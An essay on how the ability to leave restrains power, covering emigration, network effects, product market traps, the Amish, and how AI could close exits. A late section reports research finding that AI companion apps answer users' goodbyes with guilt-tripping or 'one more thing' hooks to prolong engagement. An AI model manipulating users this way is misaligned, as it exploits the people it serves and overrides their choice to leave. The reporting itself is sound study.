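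Cooperation survived in this experiment even though people were free to leave, and that freedom let them discover that they did better under rules they had at first avoided. But we can learn little from it about restraining rulers, because it had none. Every member could punish every other member, moving was free, and both groups had to admit anyone who came. If one player had held all the power to punish and could have kept the fines, the others would have needed the ability to leave for protection, and the experiment didn't test how well that would have worked.

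### Where nobody could run away

If exits restrain rulers, rulers should be stronger where geography blocks escape. The anthropologist Robert Carneiro used this idea to explain why states exist. In *A Theory of the Origin of the State* (1970), he compared villages in the Amazon basin with those in the valleys of coastal Peru, both of which fought wars. In the Amazon, the losers could move away and clear another patch of forest, so the winners had nobody to rule. The Peruvian valleys were narrow strips of fertile land between mountains, desert and sea. Once farmers had filled a valley, the losers had nowhere to go and had to pay tribute to stay on their land. Carneiro thought that chiefdoms, and eventually states, grew out of this subjection.

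He called such places circumscribed. Neighbours can hem people in just as deserts can, and he suggested that villages in the middle of a crowded region had more trouble moving away than those at its edge. Historians of precolonial Africa describe the opposite situation, in which open land was plentiful and people who disliked a ruler often moved out of his reach. Protest became more common as that land ran out.

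Economists have since tested the thesis with data. Laura Mayoral and Ola Olsson studied ancient Egypt, where farmers lived along the Nile with desert on both sides. In wetter periods, people could have made some kind of living in the desert. Mayoral and Olsson used climate records to identify these periods and found that more rain there was followed by a weaker state and, after a delay, by more political instability. Comparing Egypt with itself over time is a better test than comparing it with the Amazon, which differs from it in many other ways. But the study covers only one country, and the records are patchy. David Schönholzer looked at more places and found that early states tended to arise where good farmland bordered on much poorer land.

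Other explanations also have evidence. Joram Mayshar, Omer Moav and Luigi Pascali argue that states arose where people grew cereals, because a tax collector can find and carry off a grain harvest much more easily than cassava, which farmers can leave in the ground until they need it. Robert Allen, Mattia Bertazzini and Leander Heldring found that early governments in southern Iraq were more likely to form where a river had shifted away from the fields. They suggest that farmers there accepted a government because they needed someone to organise canals.

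These theories are compatible. A village might willingly accept a canal-builder as its leader and find, two generations later, that his grandson is taking half its grain. Whether the villagers could do anything about it would depend partly on whether there was land nearby where they could live. The evidence for Carneiro's theory is suggestive, and it supports the limited claim that rulers can take more from people who can't leave.

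### What happens to those who stay

People who leave can make life worse for those who stay, even if the threat of their leaving would have helped. In the five years after the failed revolutions of 1848, more than a million Germans emigrated to the United States, many of them for political reasons. *Exit and Voice*, a study of Germany from 1848 to 1933, finds that where emigration between 1848 and 1854 was one standard deviation higher, the Nazi share of the vote was later 0.1 to 0.3 standard deviations higher. Earlier and later waves of emigration, which had economic causes, had no such effect. This suggests that it mattered who left and not just how many, though some eighty years separate the emigration from the Nazi vote, and the places that produced the most political emigrants may have differed in other ways.

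More recent emigration raises the same concern. *Mass Emigration and the Erosion of Liberal Democracy* (Auer and Schaub, 2024) examines Central and Eastern Europe, which many people have left since 2004. It argues that emigrants tend to be more politically liberal than those who stay, so large numbers of departures can damage liberal democracy at home. A young Hungarian who moves to Vienna because she dislikes her government makes that government slightly more likely to win the next election.

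The case for restricting exit is stronger when the people leaving have skills that others need to survive. The liberal political philosophers Gillian Brock and Michael Blake disagreed about such cases in *Debating Brain Drain* (2015). A country such as Malawi trains a small number of doctors at public expense, and many of them can earn far more abroad. Brock argues that a poor state may require skilled citizens to serve for a limited period before they leave, or tax them afterwards, but only if the government is legitimate and is trying to meet its people's needs, the shortage is severe, and students know about the obligation when they accept their training.

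Blake replies with a series of cases. It would clearly be wrong for Malawi to kidnap a Japanese doctor and make her work there for a year, however many lives she would save. It would also be wrong to stop a Japanese doctor on holiday in Malawi from going home until she has done a year's work. It seems wrong, too, to force a Malawian doctor to practise medicine if she has signed no contract and would rather work in her father's restaurant. Blake asks why stopping a Malawian doctor from emigrating should be any different. Everyone in Malawi has some duty to help build a decent society, but the state would be making one person give up the life she wants while asking little of anybody else.

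Brock answers that liberals already accept progressive taxes, which take far more from some people than from others. Blake thinks taking someone's money differs from deciding how she must use her talents, since a person who pays a high tax can still choose her work and where to live. I think he is right, but the Malawian doctor's education complicates his comparison. Unlike the Japanese tourist, who owes Malawi nothing, she has had years of training that her neighbours paid for.

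They also disagree about whether restrictions would help. Blake notes that the chance of emigrating encourages people to train, that emigrants send home large sums, and that many eventually return with new skills. Evidence from the Philippines gives some support to the point about training. Paolo Abarcar and Caroline Theoharides found that when the United States issued more visas to foreign nurses, about nine additional Filipinos qualified as nurses for each one who left. But the Philippines has many private nursing schools that can expand quickly. If a country has one medical school with a fixed number of places, more applicants won't produce more doctors.

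The game suggests another reason for caution. A health ministry that can't stop its nurses from leaving has to consider why they go, and many go because they aren't physically safe. If the ministry could make them stay, it would have less reason to put guards on the night shift. The threat of leaving only helps with problems the ministry can solve, though. Malawi could make its hospitals safer, but it couldn't match British salaries, however many doctors threatened to go.

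The two philosophers are closer on policy than their principles suggest. Brock accepts temporary service and taxes on those who leave, but not a permanent ban, and she wouldn't give these powers to a government that abuses its people. Blake rejects compulsory service, but he accepts redistributive taxes and agrees that other countries may refuse to admit an emigrant. He also allows that extreme circumstances might override the right to leave. His argument is against forcing people to stay when they have agreed to nothing, so it leaves room for a bursary that a student must repay if she goes abroad early. That seems better than closing the border. A doctor who is desperate to leave still can, although she will owe money, and the hospital gets some compensation.

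Blake's strongest argument is that a rule giving legitimate states such a power would also be useful to states that merely claim to be legitimate. In 1972 the Soviet Union began charging educated emigrants for the cost of their degrees. It could have defended this in terms much like Brock's, but the charge fell mainly on Jews who wanted to leave for Israel, and few of them could afford it.

### Rich people and taxes

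Wealthy people have the kind of exit that Clark and colleagues describe, because governments need their investments and money can leave more easily than workers can. The economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan welcomed this in *The Power to Tax* (1980), because they thought governments would otherwise take as much as they could. But Clark and colleagues point out that what the state takes from the citizen in the game could be an unfair advantage over other people. The threat of leaving can protect a minority from persecution, but it could also protect a landlord from paying for the roads his tenants use.

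Rich people seem to move less than politicians fear. In a 2016 study of American tax records, Cristobal Young and colleagues found that about 2.4 per cent of people earning a million dollars or more moved to another state in a year, compared with 2.9 per cent of the general population. Millionaires often have businesses, clients and children at school where they live. People who haven't settled respond more to tax rates. Henrik Kleven and colleagues found that the number of highly paid foreigners in Denmark roughly doubled after the country offered them a low tax rate for their first few years.

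These figures don't establish how much power the wealthy have. A low rate of departure could mean that few rich people would leave even if taxes rose, but it could also mean that they stayed because the government, afraid of losing them, kept taxes low.

Blake's view of tax exiles follows from his view of doctors. He is willing to accept that the actor Gérard Depardieu, who took Russian citizenship during a row over French taxes, behaved badly, but not that France had the right to make him stay. This view still allows France to collect what he owed before he left. Several countries, including France and the United States, also tax some people, when they leave, on gains from assets they haven't yet sold. An entrepreneur whose shares rose by ten million euros while she lived in Lyon can't avoid tax on that gain by moving to Geneva a week before she sells them. Someone who values the right to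 leave can accept this tax, provided the entrepreneur would have owed roughly the same if she had stayed and sold.

Even a tax like this can end up trapping people. In 1931, during a banking crisis, the German government introduced a tax on wealthy people who moved abroad, to stop them taking their capital with them. The Nazis kept the tax after 1933, lowered the threshold to cover many more people, and used it to seize the property of Jews who were trying to escape.

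## How does a technology that nobody is forced to use stop being optional?

A technology can stop being optional when other people adopt it and shops, friends and offices adjust to its users. No law requires anyone to own a car, a bank card or a smartphone, but a person who gives one up may no longer be able to reach a supermarket, hear about her friends' plans or book a doctor's appointment.

### Cities built for cars

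The social critic Ivan Illich called the most complete form of this a radical monopoly. It exists when a whole type of industrial product, whatever the brand, becomes the only way to meet a pressing need because the ways people used to meet it for themselves no longer work. In *Tools for Conviviality* (1973), Illich contrasted this with an ordinary monopoly. If Coca-Cola were the only soft-drink maker in Nicaragua that could afford modern advertising, it might drive out the others, but Nicaraguans could still drink water.

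Cars were his main example, in that book and in *Energy and Equity* (1973). In a hypothetical town where everyone walks to the grocer, the first few families to buy cars gain a great deal and do their neighbours little harm. Once half the town drives, a supermarket opens on the ring road, where land for parking is cheap. The grocer loses customers and closes. The bus loses passengers, so the company runs it once an hour instead of every ten minutes. Parents stop letting children walk to school because the road is now dangerous, and drive them instead, which makes the road more dangerous still. A woman who never bought a car used to walk ten minutes for her bread and now has to walk fifty, partly along a road with no pavement. Doing without a car is no longer a practical choice for her, though she can choose among a dozen makes.

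Illich doubted that even the drivers had gained much. In a passage reprinted as *Ivan Illich on Cars*, he added up the hours a typical American man spent driving, parking, and earning the money for the car, petrol, insurance and fines. The total was 1,600 hours a year for 7,500 miles, or less than five miles an hour. People in countries with no transport industry walked at about the same speed and spent a much smaller share of their time travelling.

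Most drivers would find this calculation unfair, and in some ways it is. Much of the total is time spent earning money, and a surgeon works far fewer hours than a cleaner to pay for the same car. The average also hides the trips that matter most, such as a drive to hospital at night. But drivers who object that they need their cars are agreeing with Illich, who complained that towns had made cars necessary. To judge whether cars made people better off, we would have to compare a driver's life with the one he would have had in a town laid out for walking, and he can't choose to live in that town on his own.

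### When everyone else is already there

Services that connect people can become hard to leave even if people's physical surroundings stay the same. Economists say a product has network effects when it becomes more useful to each person as more people use it. The telephone is the standard example.

Suppose 101 people use a messaging service. Its features are worth 2 to each of them, and every other user on it adds 0.1. A rival service has better features, worth 5, and every other user on it also adds 0.1.

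- Someone who stays with the others gets 2 + (100 × 0.1) = 12.
- Someone who leaves alone gets 5, because there is nobody to talk to.
- If all 101 leave together, each gets 5 + (100 × 0.1) = 15.

Everyone would be better off if they all moved to the rival service, yet nobody moves. Each person can know this and still be right to stay, so they need not be lazy or badly informed.

The same figures show how many people would have to move first. If n people have already moved, the next person would get 5 + 0.1n by moving and 12 − 0.1n by staying. Moving is better once n is above 35, so after 36 people have moved, the rest will follow one by one out of self-interest. But the first person to move loses 7 points until others join her. A group would need at least 72 members to be sure of gaining even if nobody followed.

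The operator of the old service can take advantage of this. It could fill the screen with advertisements or sell its users' messages, and no single user would do better by leaving as long as this made the service worse by less than 7. Unlike Hirschman's baker, the operator would get no warning from falling sales.

*Platform Competition with User-Generated Content* (2025) uses a more elaborate model to explain why Economics Job Market Rumors, a notoriously toxic gossip forum for economists, outlasted the more civil alternatives that the American Economic Association set up. The toxicity put people off, but not enough for a second forum to succeed. The example illustrates the model but doesn't test it, and clear real cases are hard to find, according to the paper. One reason may be that people can often use two services at once. A user who installs a rival messaging app and keeps the old one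 loses only a little time, so these apps sometimes replace each other. Network effects make leaving much harder where using two systems at once is expensive or impossible, as with currencies or railway gauges.

### A product that its users wish away

People who stay off a service are often worse off than they were before it existed, unlike those in the messaging example who dislike both services and lose nothing by avoiding them. A student may have been happy without Instagram when nobody used it, but once her friends arrange their parties there, she misses the parties. She might then join because she prefers being on Instagram to being left out, and still wish that nobody had invented it.

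*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) investigates how common this situation is and calls it a product market trap. Let U be how well off a person is when she uses the product, and N how well off she is when she is the only one who doesn't, with a world without the product set at 0. The usual measure of how much she benefits is U − N. She is in a trap if U − N is positive, so she keeps using the product, but U is negative, so she would be better off if the product didn't exist. For example, if U is −3 and N is −8, she would want 5 as compensation for quitting alone, but would pay up to 3 to make the product disappear for everyone.

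In the summer of 2023 they put real money behind these questions for students at American universities. They first asked users of TikTok or Instagram how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else carried on. A computer would then draw an amount at random and make that offer to a student chosen from each university, but only if the student had already said that a smaller sum would do. Asking for more than one really needed could therefore only lose a good offer. The students next named their price if all the other participants at their university had also been asked to quit. Finally, they said what they would pay, or would want to be paid, for every participant including themselves to be switched off together. The average answers among users were:

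| Four weeks without the app | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Quitting alone | would need to be paid $55 | would need to be paid $47 |
| Quitting when the others have been asked to as well | would need to be paid $39 | would need to be paid $37 |
| Everyone quitting together | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |

The fall from the first row to the second is an ordinary network effect, because the apps are less useful with fewer people on them. The new finding is the change of sign in the last row. Sixty per cent of the TikTok users and 46 per cent of the Instagram users put a negative value on the app's existence. When Bursztyn and colleagues ran the same experiment with map apps, which nobody minds other people using, the students wanted to keep them.

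Economists normally infer that people benefit from a product if they freely keep using it. This assumes that N is 0, meaning that a person who doesn't use the product is as well off as if it didn't exist. That is reasonable for a product like marmalade. But when other people's use makes it worse to go without a product, continued use shows only that a person prefers having it to going without it while others use it. An economist who saw only the $55 would conclude that TikTok benefits its users a lot, even though these users would on average have paid to be rid of it.

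*Product market traps in social media* (2026), a policy brief by the same economists, points out that a company can also raise demand for its product by making things less pleasant for people who don't use it. TikTok hides video comments from people without an account, and X hides full threads from them.

The exact figures deserve some caution. Only 57 per cent of the TikTok users and 46 per cent of the Instagram users were willing to share their account names and take part, and those who refused may like the apps more. Among those who refused the Instagram study, 39 per cent said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57 per cent of those who agreed. The mass switch-off was also hypothetical in practice, because it would happen only if the researchers recruited two-thirds of the students at a university, and their survey company had signed up about 7 per cent of undergraduates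 at the universities in the sample. But students thought it had a 45 per cent chance of happening, and those who thought it more likely put an even lower value on the app's existence. Some of the economists have since founded a company, Nomo, that helps groups take breaks from social media together, so they now have a commercial interest in the result.

The answers are also somewhat inconsistent. When the researchers asked, without involving money, whether people would rather live in a world without the app, 33 per cent of TikTok users said yes, far below the 60 per cent found when money was involved. Among Instagram users, 57 per cent said yes, compared with 46 per cent when money was involved. So it is unclear how many students are trapped, though every measure puts the share at about a third of users or more. Many others value the apps and would lose something they want if the apps were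 closed down.

### Keeping up

Some technologies stop being optional because people use them to compete for something that not everyone can have. Suppose 100 students apply for 10 university places, and a £500 course adds five marks to anyone's score. The first student to take it gains five marks on her rivals. If all 100 take it, the same ten get in as before, and the applicants have spent £50,000 between them. A student who refuses while the others pay falls behind people she would otherwise have beaten. Unlike a messaging service, which becomes more useful to its users as others join, the course gives each student less of an advantage as more people take it, while anyone who refuses falls behind more of her rivals.

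In an early draft of the social media study, Bursztyn and colleagues (2023) looked for a similar pattern among owners of consumer goods. Among Americans who had bought themselves luxury brands such as Gucci or Rolex, 44 per cent said they would prefer a world without any of those brands. Among iPhone owners, 91 per cent would rather Apple released a new model every two years than every year. Respondents had nothing at stake in their answers, and those who would prefer a world without luxury brands may just think them vulgar. But it is hard to see why so many iPhone owners would want less frequent releases unless each one put some pressure on them to replace a phone that still worked.

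This sort of race isn't always wasteful. In *Farm Prices* (1958), the economist Willard Cochrane described American farmers as on a treadmill. The first farmer to buy a better machine produces more cheaply and makes a good profit. His neighbours copy him, the harvest grows and prices fall, until the machine no longer brings anyone extra profit and a farmer without it can't cover his costs. Farmers had little choice but to adopt the machines, and many who were slow to do so lost their farms. But everybody who buys food has gained from the lower prices, and a rule protecting farmers who wanted to keep their horses would have made bread more expensive for people much poorer than they were.

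### When the counter closes

People can ignore a new way of doing things as long as the old way survives, but it may not survive for long once most people have left it. Suppose a council spends £60,000 a year on a counter where people pay bills and fill in paper forms. With 20,000 visits a year, each costs £3. Once three-quarters of those visits have moved to the website, each remaining visit costs £12, and closing the counter looks sensible. The people who still come tend to be those who found it hardest to switch. The council can reasonably say that hardly anyone uses the counter, but the number of visits doesn't measure how badly the remaining 5,000 are needed. Cash has the same problem. A café that takes two cash payments a day must still count the till and carry the money to a bank, whose nearest branch may have closed.

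Even in rich countries, many people lack the skills or the connection to get online. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee reported in *Digital exclusion* (2023) that about 2.4 million people in Britain could not complete a single basic task needed to get online, and that 1.7 million households had no internet connection. Some of these people have relatives who fill in forms for them, but a woman who has to give her son her bank password to get this help can no longer easily keep her money private from him.

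Arkansas provided an extreme example in 2018, when it made some adults on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, prove each month that they were working or exempt. At first they could report only through a website, which closed every night from nine until seven. About 18,000 people lost their insurance within months. Benjamin Sommers and colleagues surveyed the people affected for the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2019 and estimated that more than 95 per cent of them already met the requirement or should have been exempt. People who qualified were therefore losing their insurance, though it isn't possible to say how many lost it because of the website, since a third of those subject to the requirement had never heard of it.

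Better evidence about cause and effect comes from the closure of American Social Security offices, where people can apply for disability benefits in person. *Who Is Screened Out?* (Deshpande and Li, 2019) compared areas whose nearest office had closed with areas whose office would close later. The number of people receiving disability benefits fell by 16 per cent after a closure, and it fell most among people with little education and low earnings. Applicants still had the option to telephone or travel to another office, but crowding at the remaining offices seems to have deterred more people than the longer journey did.

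Keeping a passport counter open costs money that could go to nurses or lower taxes, and most people prefer to renew online. A website gives a housebound man access to the service, but his neighbour without a computer loses access if the counter closes. Keeping the counter open alongside the website serves both, and some governments have passed similar laws to keep cash and public offices available.

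### Does technology give people more ways to live?

Technology also creates options, and few people would exchange theirs for those of a medieval peasant, who didn't need a smartphone but had no antibiotics, no books and no realistic hope of leaving the village. Kevin Kelly, a founder of the technology magazine *Wired*, argues that losses like the ones above are real but that the gains outweigh them.

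Kelly (2010) argues in *What Technology Wants* that each invention gives some people their first chance to do what they are best at. Someone born with a gift for film-making in 1700, for example, could never have found out that she had it. He concludes that we owe the same chance to people whose tools don't exist yet. Kelly came to this view slowly, having spent most of his twenties wandering through Asia with a sleeping bag and some cameras. He changed his mind when he saw the early internet bring together people who could never have met otherwise, and decided that cars, chainsaws and even television had multiplied people's possibilities in similar ways.

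He states the claim modestly in places. In a 2010 interview, EconTalk summarised his position as the view that a technology's benefits usually outweigh its costs, perhaps only by a little. Small gains add up over centuries. He doesn't promise happiness either. In 2025 he told the television series Wisdom Keepers that technology gives us choices, adding that "we can still do the old ways". He has lived by this himself. When he wrote the book, he had no smartphone or laptop, and his children had grown up without television.

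In a 2009 essay excerpted by Culture Making, Kelly also considers the objection that many of these choices are fake or are traps. He accepts that there is some truth in it, since technology as a whole tends to favour the choices that extend its own reach, but he thinks the evidence that it expands real choices is much stronger. A reviewer in American Scientist found this hard to reconcile with Kelly's belief that technology now changes us more than we can change it. The reviewer asked why anyone should expect to have more choices if the machinery is taking over.

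The two beliefs can both be true if some kinds of option are growing while others shrink. The options that grow are mostly things a person can do by using the technology, such as training as a radiographer, video-calling a sister in Manila, or surviving an infection that would have killed her grandmother. Options that one person can exercise alone also tend to survive, so Kelly is right about old ways of this kind. Anybody can still bake bread in a wood oven or write letters with a fountain pen.

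The options that disappear are mostly those that need other people to take part. A man can still weave cloth on a hand loom, but he can't support a family by it, because nobody will pay him for a week's work that a factory does in minutes. He can write letters, but he can't make his friends answer on paper. He could keep a horse in Birmingham if he were rich enough, but he would find nowhere to leave it when he went into town. The old way survives as a hobby, but it is no longer a practical way to live among other people. Kelly could do without a smartphone in 2010 because people still assumed that most others might not have one with them.

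Counting options is a poor guide, as the colonies with identical rules showed, though Kelly surely wins by that measure. The gains and losses also go to different people. Text messages gave deaf people a telephone they could use, while digital parking meters stopped some 85-year-olds who can't work the app from driving. It seems fair to say that technology has given most people many more lives to choose from, but that this doesn't make any particular technology optional, since a person can have a thousand new careers open to her and need a phone to pursue any of them.

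### How the Amish refuse

Unlike the people discussed so far, the Amish refuse technologies as a group. They are Kelly's favourite example of people who choose their tools well. They don't oppose technology as such, and in his essay *Amish Hackers*, Kelly describes them as ingenious tinkerers whose practices vary from one group to another. The journalist Todd Weiss (2013), reporting from Elizabethtown, Pennsylvania, found them using natural-gas refrigerators and compressed-air blenders, but mostly not computers or home internet connections.

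Amish church districts make their own decisions about technology. Each is usually made up of twenty to forty families who live close enough to visit one another by horse and buggy, and its mostly unwritten rules, the *Ordnung*, cover both dress and machinery. New devices tend to arrive before anyone has ruled on them. A few enthusiasts try one out and, as Boing Boing's *Kevin Kelly's WHAT TECHNOLOGY WANTS* (2010) explains, report back on how it affects the rhythms of their lives. Neighbours watch what happens to the family, and the bishop may ask the family to stop using the device. Twice a year, before communion, the baptised members meet, the ministers go through the rules and any changes, and each man and woman is asked to agree. The district may put off communion until nearly everyone does.

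The Amish mainly consider how a device would affect the community. A car would let members live and work miles apart, so districts forbid members to own one, though they may ride in someone else's. A telephone in the kitchen would interrupt meals and replace visits, so many districts allow one only in a shed at the end of the lane, where people can ring the vet but won't chat for an hour. Kelly's essay concludes that the Amish ban more than they adopt, and that they judge new things by experience instead of theory. Most societies adopt a technology first and discuss its effects once it has become hard to give up.

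Collective refusal works because it removes the penalties that fall on someone who refuses alone. In the messaging example, one person who left alone lost 7 points, but when 101 people left together, each gained 3. An Amish farmer can reach his school, church, harness shop and cousins by horse because the people around him don't have cars either. His neighbours don't expect him to answer texts, and no rival shames him with a faster tractor. A man in a Phoenix suburb who gave up his car alone would get none of these benefits.

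An Amish district has to enforce such an agreement, and it does so by shunning members who persist in breaking it. A woman who wants a computer has to persuade her district to allow one, move to a more lenient district, or leave the Amish. Collective refusal protects a way of life from the outside world by limiting what each member may do.

The arrangement also depends on people who live differently. Kelly describes a cottage industry that buys ordinary electric blenders and sewing machines and replaces their motors with air-powered ones. The blenders come from factories that no Amish district would build. Members hire drivers with vans for long trips, go to hospital for serious illness, and sell furniture to customers who found the shop by car. If everyone in Pennsylvania became Amish, nobody would be left to drive the vans, so the Amish way couldn't spread to everybody in its present form.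 This is a weak criticism of the Amish, since hardly anyone in a modern economy could manage without people who do other work.

The more serious difficulty is that the surrounding society can make a technology a condition of doing business. In the late 1960s, the dairies that bought milk from Amish farmers in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, began to insist on refrigerated bulk tanks, which normally ran on mains electricity. A farmer who refused would have lost his buyer. After much discussion, the bishops accepted the tanks, provided that diesel engines cooled them, but still refused to allow milk collection on Sundays. The dairies agreed, which they would hardly have done for one farmer with the same scruples.

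## How could AI close exits or make them useless?

The Amish bishops could refuse Sunday milk collection because the dairies wanted their milk. If the dairies had been able to make milk without farmers, they would have had little reason to agree. Advanced AI could make most workers unnecessary in the same way. It could also weaken exit in more ordinary ways, by making services harder to give up, making the alternatives more alike, or changing what people want. Researchers have measured some of these effects in products people already use. The larger claims are forecasts about systems that don't exist yet and rest on argument.

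### Goodbyes that don't end the conversation

AI companion apps let people chat with an artificial friend or partner, and most of them earn more the longer their users stay. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied what these apps do when a user tries to leave. They first looked for farewells in three collections of conversations, and found them in between 11.5 and 23.2 per cent of conversations, more often in long ones. An app can therefore often detect that a user is about to leave.

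The researchers then ran 200 conversations on each of six popular apps. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, and then the app received a goodbye from a prepared list. On the five commercial apps, an average of 37.4 per cent of the replies were emotionally manipulative, ranging from 13.5 per cent on Chai to 59 per cent on PolyBuzz. The most common kind suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Others said that the companion would suffer, hinted at something the user would miss, or described physically holding the user back. The sixth app, Flourish, which belongs to a public benefit corporation and focuses on wellbeing, produced no manipulative replies, so the problem seems to lie in how companies design companions and not in the technology itself.

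To measure the effect, De Freitas and his co-authors had 1,161 American adults chat with a bot called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. People who got a neutral reply stayed another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 more messages on average. When Jessie replied that she wanted to say one more thing before they went, the averages were 98 seconds and 3.60 messages. The other four manipulative replies also kept people longer than the neutral one, but by less. People stayed out of curiosity after the "one more thing" reply, and anger accounted for some of the extra messages after all five manipulative replies, but enjoyment didn't explain the effect. Of 250 people who wrote back to a manipulative reply, three-quarters repeated that they were leaving, and many were polite.

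A minute and a half is a short delay, and some participants may have been in no hurry to leave, since they said goodbye only because the experiment told them to. The experiment also tested leaving a conversation, not giving up an app, and De Freitas and colleagues note that companion apps lose many of their users in the long run.

In a separate test, 1,137 people read a single goodbye and the companion's reply. Those who saw the companion plead or grab the user's arm were much more inclined to stop using the app than those who saw a neutral reply. More worryingly, those who saw the "one more thing" reply were not, although it had kept people in the chat the longest. Users can't punish a company for a tactic they don't notice, so the company doesn't face the pressure that makes Hirschman's baker improve his bread when customers notice it is burnt.

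### Losing a model, and being remembered by one

Companies can also take away a service that people want to keep. GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT from May 2024 until 7 August 2025, when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed most users' access to it. Users protested on X with the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI brought the model back within days. On 13 February 2026, OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good, with about two weeks' notice.

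In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from the August protest. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13 per cent described relying on it for work. One person who ran a creative business called the model a partner and said its sudden removal was a huge blow. Others objected mainly to having no say, including one who wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

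*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 posts over eight months of the protest. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 per cent mentioned trust or a continuing relationship and 28 per cent said no alternative was equivalent. Hardly any posts were mainly about what to switch to.

Neither sample represents ChatGPT's users. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270. All the posts used a hashtag that called for keeping the model, and people who switched happily had no reason to post. But the studies do show that some people feel they have nowhere to go even when they can choose from several other chatbots. When protest failed, these users could do little, because only OpenAI had the model and nobody could take it elsewhere. According to Wu, four days after the retirement OpenAI also withdrew the latest version from its service for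 software developers, leaving a version from November 2024 as the newest available there.

A user's history with an AI may also tie her to its provider. Dorri and Zwick (2025), in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, argue that friends can forgive and change partly because both of them forget. An AI provider can keep and search every conversation and choose which ones to bring up. If a user disputes a decision, the provider can quote what she said three years ago, while she has only her memory of it. Dorri and Zwick think this imbalance makes people dependent on the provider. They propose a theory but don't test it with data.

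Their theory implies that leaving gets harder with time. Suppose a woman has spent three years telling an AI assistant about her diabetes, her mother's care and her difficult manager. A rival is slightly better but has none of this information, and she would need 40 hours to explain it all again. Her current provider can raise its price or let its service get worse, and she will still be right to stay as long as the difference is worth less to her than those 40 hours. Network effects keep people on a messaging service in a similar way, but she can switch assistants without anyone else moving with her. If she could take her records along, she would avoid most of that work.

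Businesses can also find it hard to switch AI models. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues, 2025) lists "reduced optionality" among the harms that can arise when companies build products on other companies' AI. An application built around one model's quirks may be expensive to move to another model.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect the pressure to use AI to grow much stronger. They predict that as AI carries more of people's conversation and entertainment, those who avoid it will be increasingly cut off. They think people may eventually be able to reach some parts of culture only through an AI, much as they now need a lawyer to deal with the courts.

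### When every employer uses the same model

A worker who wants to leave a bad employer needs another one to hire her. Many employers now screen applicants with software. If they all use the same software, which researchers call algorithmic monoculture, they may all turn her down for the same reason.

If employers use the same AI model to screen applicants, it could be useless for someone rejected by one to try the others. Suppose ten employers each reject half of their applicants. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten reject a particular applicant is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1 per cent. If they all use one model that always gives her the same answer, the chance is 50 per cent, and it stays the same however many more employers using that model she applies to.

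Real hiring lies somewhere between these extremes. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) compares how the same applicants fared at different companies that screened them with 42 models from one supplier, pymetrics. Some companies shared a model, so a rejection from one automatically meant a rejection from another. Applicants would have to send 25 applications to bring their risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

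The study also compared its results with data from earlier research, in which economists sent 83,000 applications to 108 large American firms. Rejections there followed almost exactly the pattern that independent decisions would produce. Shared software therefore seems to have created a problem that applicants didn't face before. But having to send 15 more applications is much less serious than having no chance.

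Large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could make employers' decisions more alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) simulates firms that use these models to screen candidates and measures the share of candidates every firm rejects. In one version, all the firms use the same model, as they might if they bought screening from the same service. In others, each firm picks a model at random, either from one company's models or from a wider set.

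Using models from different companies may not make the decisions independent, because those models can make similar mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the errors that GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions. Correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Some of the answers may have been in the models' training data, which makes these figures less reliable.

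Even a high correlation is hard to interpret. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two models may fail on the same questions because those questions are difficult, even if the models have little in common. Whether models agree too much depends on how much agreement one would expect anyway, and on which models and questions one compares.

Monoculture could also make discrimination harder to escape. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) cites research which found that American employers were, on average, slightly less likely to call back Black applicants than white ones, but that the gap varied widely between employers. A Black applicant who met a biased employer had a reasonable chance of finding a fairer one. If employers replaced their recruiters with models that shared a bias, she could lose that chance even if average discrimination stayed the same.

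*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether a shared algorithm shuts people out. Suppose three firms each want to hire one of four candidates, and all use the same ranking. The first firm hires the top candidate, the second hires the runner-up, whom the first had rejected, and the third hires the next. One candidate is left without a job, but that would happen under any ranking because there are only three jobs.

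This is a good reply when firms have to fill their posts from whoever is left. It is weaker when each firm sets a pass mark and never considers anyone below it. A shared ranking also leaves the same person at the bottom the next time the firms hire, while firms with different tastes would spread the rejections across more people.

The measurements here all concern hiring or the models themselves. If landlords, insurers and banks also came to rely on a few models, people with unusual records could have trouble everywhere at once. Someone who had just left an enclosed religious community might have no credit history, exam results or previous landlord. A sympathetic bank manager can sometimes approve a loan anyway. If every bank used the same model and it rejected applicants without these records, that person would be refused at every bank.

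### Changing what people want

An AI that could talk people out of wanting to leave wouldn't need to make leaving difficult. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this kind of influence in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Another program rated the conversations, so that no researcher saw what users had written.

They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI could convince her that the forest is only scrub. It could pressure her into ranking jobs above conservation when that isn't her view. Or it could draft a public comment for her that says something she doesn't believe.

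A transcript rarely shows what a user truly values or does next, so the study mostly measured the potential for these harms. The most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. About one in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. Rates were higher when people asked about relationships, lifestyle or health.

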